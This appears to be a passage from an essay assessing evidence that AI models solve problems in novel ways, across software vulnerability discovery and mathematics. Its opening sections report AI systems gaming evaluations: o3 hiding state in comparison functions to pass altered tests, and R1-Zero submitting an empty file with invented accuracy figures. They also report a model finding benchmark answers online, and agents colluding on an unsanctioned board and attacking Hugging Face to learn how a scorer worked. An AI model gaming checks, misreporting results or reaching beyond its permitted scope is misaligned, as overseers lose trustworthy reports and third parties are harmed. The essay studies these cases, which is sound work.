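Other cases are harder to explain this way. One altered SWE-bench test required two objects to be unequal, then compared their order, then required them to be equal. o3 wrote a comparison function that set a hidden marker when the test compared the objects' order, and afterwards judged equality by a different rule. Overriding comparisons and storing hidden state are both old tricks, but o3 had to combine them to fit the sequence of steps in a test that Zhong and colleagues had just altered. This exact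 solution is very unlikely to have been in its training data.

Like the OpenBSD flaw, this is combinational creativity in Boden's sense. These studies suggest that models mostly reuse known kinds of exploit and sometimes adapt them skilfully to a test they have not seen before. To find out whether models can invent a new kind, researchers would need a model whose training data they can search and a loophole that no known trick can exploit.

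### What a language model adds to blind search

The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to discover how to ride boxes, but o3 found ways around METR's scorers within single runs. Almost no randomly written program would run, let alone find a correct answer in another program's memory, so the model has a huge advantage over blind search. Some of that advantage comes from general knowledge of programming, and some may come from memory of similar exploits.

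Language models can also use information about how they are evaluated. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes deduced which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

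Hiding the evaluator from a model is a good test of whether such planning depends on seeing it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell to nearly zero, although honest performance also declined. This is consistent with models tailoring their exploits to the tests they read.

The models' own explanations are weaker evidence. Thaman found that models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of what the designers wanted. OpenAI also let METR check some of o3's private reasoning, which matched what the model had openly described.

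AISI found this much less dependable in newer models, which often cheated without reasoning about it in the transcript. When asked afterwards, they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

A transcript is most convincing when it contains a claim about the evaluator that the model's code then depends on. In its reasoning, R1-Zero wrote that the checker did not load the trained model, and its submission could pass only if that was true. It is much harder to tell from the text whether R1-Zero also believed it was cheating.

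In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents had been helping each other cheat through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to a passage from the investigators' report quoted by Willison (2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and many were already confident that their task was impossible. The agents' messages are better evidence of this motive than a model's answer to a later question, because the agents wrote them to coordinate and other agents acted on them. The attack counts as unanticipated because OpenAI did not foresee that the agents would attack another company to pass the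 test. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it surprised even her. The attack was also a large search by many agents over several days, and SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

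## Field evidence from unknown flaws in real software

Researchers who test whether models find loopholes usually build the test themselves, so they can work out afterwards which loopholes it contained. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an operating system or a web browser. A model that finds a zero-day vulnerability in one has found a flaw that the developers overlooked, sometimes for decades. These discoveries therefore look like unusually good evidence of novel problem solving.

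But much simpler programs also find unknown flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and alter the inputs that reach new parts, which makes fuzzing a kind of evolutionary search. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers on widely used open-source projects. A fuzzer doesn't understand the code, yet the flaws it finds are just as new to the developers as those a language model finds. To learn anything about problem solving, we need to know which flaws a model finds that a fuzzer would miss, how much help the model had and how often it failed.

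### Two early finds

In October 2024, an agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the security team that built the agent with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. In a message quoted by Wheeler (2024) in *Re: AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results*, Alfredo Ortega says he had already found a memory error in OpenBSD around February 2024, using a simple tool and the language model Mistral-Medium.

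Big Sleep had a good deal of help from its team, which gave it a recent change to SQLite's code with the programmer's description and asked it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. SQLite numbers a table's columns and uses −1 as a special marker for a row's built-in identifier. One function treated this marker as an ordinary column number and wrote outside the memory reserved for the result.

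The agent found this flaw while pursuing a slightly different bug. Its first test failed because it needed a missing extension, so the agent looked for a built-in substitute and tried again. It had described the suspected problem vaguely, but it explained the actual flaw precisely after the program crashed. The crash came from a check that SQLite's programmers had written for exactly this condition and that the released version leaves out. An important part of the insight therefore came from the evaluator.

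Google Project Zero then spent 150 hours of processor time fuzzing for the flaw and did not find it. OSS-Fuzz had missed it because its version of SQLite did not include the affected extension. The team still thought that a fuzzer designed for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before attackers could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

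In 2025, Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he first tested the model on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. That flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for this kind of error, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

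Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering every command that the server accepts. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but its other reports included a similar flaw that he did not know about. When one connection logs a user off, the server releases its record of that user, even though a second connection in the same session may still be reading it. He estimates that there was about one good report for every 50 bad ones. If the true success rate for the known flaw was 1%, another 100 runs would all miss it about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), so we can learn very little about what a model can find from a handful of attempts.

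The new flaw was closely related to the old one, and Heelan had named the kind of error to look for. Some of o3's reports also explained, without his asking, that his repair for the first flaw was inadequate because a second connection could still use the record just after its release. Heelan had exploited the same property in an earlier find but had not thought of it here. Other o3 reports proposed the same inadequate repair.

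### Planted flaws and a fuzzer for comparison

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. At the semifinal in August 2024, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws and one real bug in SQLite, according to DARPA (2024). Google Project Zero got the idea of trying Big Sleep on SQLite from that bug. In the final a year later, the systems of seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

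Those 54 discoveries are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws were easy to find. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, therefore compares the teams with an ordinary fuzzer that had up to six hours and three attempts at each target.

| Language | Planted flaws | Fuzzer found | Teams found, fuzzer missed | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
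| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer could find over half of the flaws. The comparison somewhat favours the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on entry points that led to a flaw, whereas the teams had to divide their effort among as many as 50 entry points per program. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test how well the systems could repair them.

The 22 flaws that only the teams found are much better evidence of what language models add. Reaching some of them required a valid file in a complicated format. A fuzzer that alters random bytes in a compressed file usually makes it unreadable, while a language model can read the code that unpacks the file and write a valid one. Every team's system combined several techniques, so nobody can be certain that the models were responsible. However, one team, FuzzingBrain, added only language models to ordinary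 fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer missed.

For 15 of the 22, the teams also had the recent code change that contained the flaw. As with Big Sleep, the models did best when they had only a small amount of suspicious code to examine. Two of the flaws that nobody found required exact calculations, such as encrypting data, and the models kept making up the results.

Repairs were less trustworthy than discoveries of flaws, for which a crash is good evidence. In a separate laboratory test, the researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Its repairs passed all automatic checks in 53 cases, but human reviewers rejected 20 of those. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without correcting its cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat, so the absence of a crash is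 poor evidence that a flaw has been fixed.

The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and the later analysis counts 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced all 27 issues on their list. Some did not count as security problems under the affected project's own rules. OSS-Fuzz had already found one, which the project had not yet fixed.

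### How Anthropic searched

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview fewer hints. For each project, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Then they assigned a separate agent to each file, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent tested its guesses by running the program, using AddressSanitizer to detect crashes.

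When an agent reported a bug, another copy of the model checked whether the bug was real and interesting. This check was meant to remove bugs that were real but trivial. Human reviewers examined the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to developers.

The crash detector probably made the results so reliable. The team had earlier used the same approach with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent 112 bugs to Firefox's developers, and Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 were real. They chose memory errors partly because these are so easy to verify, so we can't infer from the perfect score how the models would do with flaws that cause no crash.

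The researchers also ran a broader test in which they counted failures. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest grades and took full control of ten programs. It therefore caused no crash at more than nine in ten entry points. All the models attempted the same targets, so a selection effect cannot explain the difference between them.

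The largest improvement was in writing exploits, working attacks that use a flaw. Given flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in another 29 cases it gained control of the processor's registers. The test left out the sandbox that normally confines an attack on the browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks.

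Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the model transferred ability from one kind of problem to another, which the hide-and-seek agents could barely do. But only Anthropic knows what the training included, and a model that learns to write and debug software also gets a lot of practice at finding bugs.

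### A 27-year-old contradiction

The OpenBSD flaw lay in code that keeps track of which data has arrived over a network connection. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes that a computer sends. The receiving computer reports which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Three mistakes in that code had to work together:

- OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the beginning. This was normally harmless.
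- If a single report both closed the only gap in the list and opened a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed. Using such a null pointer crashes the system. It seemed impossible for this to happen, because a number in the report would have had to come both before one point and after a later one.
- The byte numbers wrap round to zero after 2<sup>32</sup>, like the hours on a clock. To decide whether a comes before b, the code checked whether a − b was negative when stored as a signed 32-bit integer. This gives the right answer only if the two numbers are less than half the full circle apart.

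On a clock, eight is five hours before one and five hours after three. Byte numbers that are far enough apart can behave the same way. Because the check was missing, the software accepted such numbers, so the "impossible" condition could be met.

All three mistakes are of familiar kinds, but as far as anyone knows, this bug had not been found before. The code had been in OpenBSD since 1998, and its developers take security unusually seriously, so they would probably have fixed the bug if they had known about it. The first mistake does nothing by itself, and the second is safe as long as the comparison works, so spotting a suspicious line was not enough to find the bug. A reader had to ask why the dangerous path seemed unreachable and notice that the reason was false.

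Another of the model's finds, in the video library FFmpeg, is closer to simple recognition. FFmpeg used a table to record which slice of a picture each small block belonged to, and it marked empty positions with the largest value that fits in 16 bits. The slice counter had no upper limit, so it could reach that value, and the decoder would then treat an empty position as a real one. This is much like the flaw Big Sleep had found in SQLite, where code also treated a special marker as an ordinary number.

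The weakness in FFmpeg dates from 2003 and became dangerous after a code change in 2010. Fuzzers had tested the library heavily without finding it, which is not surprising because real video has only a handful of slices per frame. Ordinary videos probably also run the faulty lines often, so a fuzzer that looks for new code would not focus on them. Someone who reads the code can see that the counter and the table have different sizes. Carlini and colleagues regard the ability to find flaws this way as a qualitative difference between language models and earlier tools, and for this kind of flaw they have a good case.

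### Whether a zero-day find "must be genuine"

Anthropic's researchers had reason to prefer unknown flaws, because Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published explanations when they asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel. They argue that a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day, cannot have been in the training data, so its discovery must be genuine.

The argument depends on a flaw being unknown to everyone, but Anthropic defines a zero-day as one that was unknown to the software's developers. Someone else may have described the bug on a forum or reported it to a different project that uses the same code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a fuzzing service had already found one of the supposedly new flaws. It is hard to believe that OpenBSD's developers missed a public description of the OpenBSD flaw for years. The assumption that nobody knew of the flaw is weaker for thousands of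 less serious flaws in less carefully maintained programs, though it is probably still right in most cases.

The model had certainly seen similar flaws, even if nobody had seen this one before. Big Sleep's designers relied on such similarity when they chose to start from recent code changes. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". The model may therefore have recognised a familiar pattern in unfamiliar code. Each flaw has to be judged separately for how far finding it went beyond recognition, and the OpenBSD case went further than the FFmpeg one.

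Finding a new instance of a known kind of flaw is also different from finding a new kind. Security researchers occasionally find a new kind, as they did in 2018 with the Spectre attacks, which showed that secrets can leak from the way processors guess which instructions will come next. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, has received many AI-generated reports. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools find new instances of established errors, and that his project has not yet seen any of them report a vulnerability "of a novel kind".

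Carlini and colleagues agree that the model used well-understood techniques, but reply that most people who find and exploit flaws do the same. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands more of a machine than of a professional. It also makes the claim more modest, because it puts the model on a par with people who skilfully apply known methods to new code.

Some of the model's exploits are better evidence of ingenuity than the flaws themselves. In one attack on Linux, Mythos Preview prepared a single block of data that one part of the system would read as a network scheduler and another as a user's credentials. The block could serve both uses because they depended on different fields. This looks like a sophisticated example of Boden's combinational creativity. But the exploit started from flaws that were already public, so the argument about zero-days does not rule out help from published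 work.

### Small models that knew where to look

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that these finds required an exceptional model. It gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models it tested detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text). Another small model identified the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

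The OpenBSD results were much less uniform than the FreeBSD ones. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain in one run and suggested essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". In a separate test by the firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

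The obvious objection is that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine and what kinds of bugs to look for. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a program has 1,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw, and that a model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound files. Given only the flawed file, the model looks perfect, but if it has to scan the whole program, it raises about 50 false alarms for one real find, which is roughly the ratio Heelan saw with o3.

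AISLE answered with a tool called nano-analyzer, which scans a codebase without being told where the flaw is. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. The tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, describes a less clear-cut outside test of the tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely available models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, and clearbluejar needed another run to interpret that result properly.

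These experiments make Mythos Preview's reasoning about individual flaws look less exceptional. The models could hardly have learned the answers from an announcement made a week earlier, so some small models evidently can follow even the contradiction in OpenBSD's code when shown it. Anthropic's larger search added a way to give a model the right code, keep looking when most attempts failed and discard false alarms. A strong model helps with all of that, but so do a good evaluator and enough money for a thousand runs.

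The experiments provide much less evidence about exploits. Recognising unsafe code is a far smaller task than building a complete attack, and the Firefox results suggest that models differ much more in their ability to build attacks.

### Confirmation from outside

When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, developers had fully fixed less than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of 15 documents and promised to release each document after the developers had time to respond. Because nobody can feasibly produce a different document with the same fingerprint later, this method proves that Anthropic had the documents in April but, as Carlini and colleagues say, nothing about their contents.

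Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, which provides some check on the quality of the unpublished findings. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from this to over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. The extrapolation is shaky because Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample. Anthropic also paid the contractors, though this does not mean they were wrong.

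Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, and its critics at AISLE sell a competing product. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort at least bases AISLE's case on public advisories and on credits that maintainers assign, which anyone can look up. He acknowledges that Anthropic may have findings that are not yet public.

Later disclosures confirmed that many of the flaws Anthropic found were real. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. The site lists a Claude model as the article's writer, so the report calls for some caution, but Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser.

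The experience at curl was very different. Stenberg never got direct access to Mythos Preview, so someone else ran it and sent him the report. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

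His result does not contradict Mozilla's. Firefox is much larger than curl, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. None of the five claims concerned memory errors, so a crash detector could not have confirmed or refuted them. Whether they were vulnerabilities depended on curl's guarantees to its users, which a model can get wrong even when it has read the code correctly.

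But the single find does not mean that curl had almost no flaws left. By October 2026 the project was preparing to fix 22 more vulnerabilities, including one that Stenberg (2026) calls "rather significant" in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Some may be in code written after the scan. Mythos Preview missed the others, at least in that one run.

In November 2026, curl received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects. The next table compares this batch with the earlier reports, using figures from Carlini and colleagues, Woeste and Stenberg.

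| Reports | Number | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox | 112 | All real bugs |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 27 | All reproduced, some not security problems |
| FuzzingBrain, after the contest | 62 | Maintainers had confirmed 43 |
| Team Atlanta, after the contest | 25 | Maintainers had confirmed or fixed 17 |
| Mythos Preview, curl | 5 | 1 vulnerability |
| OSS Scanner, curl | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

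The success rates range from 11% to 100%, largely because they measure different things. OSS Scanner submitted 45 reports of vulnerabilities, of which 41 identified real bugs but only 5 identified actual vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg considers the reports good but says they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He adds that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. This fits the way they search, since a model can look for any state the code permits, however unlikely. People sorted the findings and worked on most of the repairs, though some of the patches that came with the reports were almost exactly right. One report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

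## Mathematical and scientific results checked against the human record

Mathematics leaves less to judgement than software security, where whether a bug in curl counts as a vulnerability depends on what its developers promise users. A proof is either valid or not, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathematicians also publish their results and keep lists of unsolved problems, so it's easier than in most fields to find out whether someone has already solved a problem. A literature search is less conclusive than a check in Lean, because it can miss an earlier solution.

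### FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors (lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2) in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest cap set has four vectors. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6, and for n = 8 there are about 3<sup>1,600</sup> possibilities to search.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how DeepMind's FunSearch approached the problem:

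- People write an evaluator that measures the size of a cap set, and a program skeleton that builds one. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that does not break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns priorities, which at first treats all vectors alike.
- The system picks two priority functions from its store, favouring short ones with high scores, and asks a language model to write the next version.
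- It runs the new program, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.
- The store holds several separate populations. Every four hours the system deletes the worse half of them and restarts each from a good program in one of the others.

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any found before. Its language model had no extra training on the problem, and the results took on the order of a million samples. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would have had a 56% chance of missing it.

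Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked so well, which is different from being surprised by a particular trick. They still regard the model mainly as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

The design also left little room for specification gaming, far less than the coding agents that edited their own tests had. The skeleton excludes any vector that would break the rule, whatever priorities a program assigns, so even a strange function produces a valid cap set.

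FunSearch also searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. For large n, the largest cap sets have roughly C<sup>n</sup> vectors, and admissible sets give lower bounds on C, the capacity. One program raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read its code, they noticed that it treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came after people had spotted the symmetry. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

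It is unclear whether FunSearch should be credited with the symmetry, which was in the program but which nothing in the system identified as worth pursuing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch tended to produce symmetric solutions because short programs can describe them, and because language models learn from code that people wrote.

FunSearch did better on a test of transfer than the hide-and-seek agents. In bin packing, a program must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. FunSearch evolved a rule on small collections of items. On test collections of that size, the rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for the common "best fit" rule. On the largest collections in the same series, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the advantage grew on problems bigger than any in its training. People can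 also understand why the rule works. It fills a bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise leaves a gap large enough to be useful later.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends this approach to whole programs. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

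### What an ordinary search could have found

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, also looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Such results are easy to verify by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the correct product. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, cites later work by Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, who showed that standard combinatorial search could find some of AlphaTensor's new algorithms.

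This criticism weakens the result as evidence of an unusual ability, much as the success of fuzzers weakens the evidence from finding software flaws, but it doesn't affect whether the result was historically new. The comparison with standard search is slightly unfair to AlphaTensor, since people who search after a discovery know there is something to find.

In the natural sciences, even a result's correctness, the first thing to check, is often uncertain. Mossel also discusses GNoME, an AI system whose developers announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023. According to him, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri showed that a significant portion of these were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

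### Erdős problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on erdosproblems.com, and they have become a popular test for AI.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reports that the model had taken existing answers from the internet. The Decoder adds that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the posts disappeared. The model had usefully located papers that people working on the problems had overlooked, but the ten solutions were not evidence of novel problem solving.

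A problem can stay "open" on a list only because whoever maintains the list has not come across the solution. This also affects more careful work, such as a project discussed in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. In that project, AI screened 700 conjectures labelled open, and human experts evaluated the output. The headline figure was 13 out of 700. The survey warns against reading this as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the system found in the literature, and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open.

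Later solutions have held up much better. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Bloom had long objected to using his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and required only routine changes to known methods. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) single out three exceptions that had been the subject of many papers, and call the AI solutions to them a watershed. One of the three is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

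### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics is uncontrolled. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, he said people announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and seldom publish the prompts, so human insight may have steered the search. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

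FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with most of this by fixing the conditions beforehand. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but can consult a copy of the mathematical literature up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and does not assume the result, which closes the kinds of loophole language models have exploited elsewhere.

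A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

They then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. These extra attempts don't count towards its score, but they show how much luck was involved. The counts below include the benchmark attempts.

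| Problem | What it asks | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can n numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the pairwise sums of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
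| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates can the maximum number of edges have when a graph must avoid a two-colourable pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated successes are better evidence than a single proof would be, because a model that had memorised an answer or got lucky once would be unlikely to produce several different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four solutions to problem 126. The failures are harder to interpret. The researchers tried 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each without success, but if Astra can solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may also have found correct arguments that it could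 not translate into Lean.

Problem 1 concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. For powers of two the fraction is a half, and the best earlier construction had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra refuted the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. It did this by constructing suitable matrices, and Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

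The proof for problem 548, which dates from 1962, is short enough to outline. Suppose that a graph has n vertices and m edges, and that it does not contain a certain tree with k vertices. Take every possible ordering of the vertices, and in each one count the vertices that share an edge with the first. Every vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and each edge has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. The hard part is an inductive argument that the total can be at most (k − 2)n!. Then

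2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

Any graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree, as Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest techniques in combinatorics, but apparently nobody had found this way of using it in more than sixty years. In Boden's terms, it looks like combination. It also supports Adamczewski and Bloom's warning that a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, so a problem's reputation doesn't reliably show how much novelty its solution needed.

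By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release them. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

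Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 with published results are roughly 9% of the total. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten, so it is unclear how much guidance the model had on the rest.

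A Lean proof does not guarantee that the formal statement it proves matches the open problem. A mathematician still has to confirm this, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier results from Astra. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for the new proofs.

Mathematicians began finding mistakes in the manuscripts almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research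 mathematics.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on leading language models. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found a serious error in a proof that a person had written with AI help. GPT-6 Pro repaired the error and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that also invalidated the proof. Approval by a language model is therefore not a substitute for verification in Lean.

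Fewer people have checked whether the results are new. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines a selection of the most prominent ones and finds that at least four closely resemble work from before the release. That earlier work includes a note on the code-sharing site GitHub and an AI-generated note from December 2025, neither of which a journal search would have found. The paper's verdicts are provisional, and it acknowledges that its search could easily have missed a 1980s paper in Russian or an unpublished talk.

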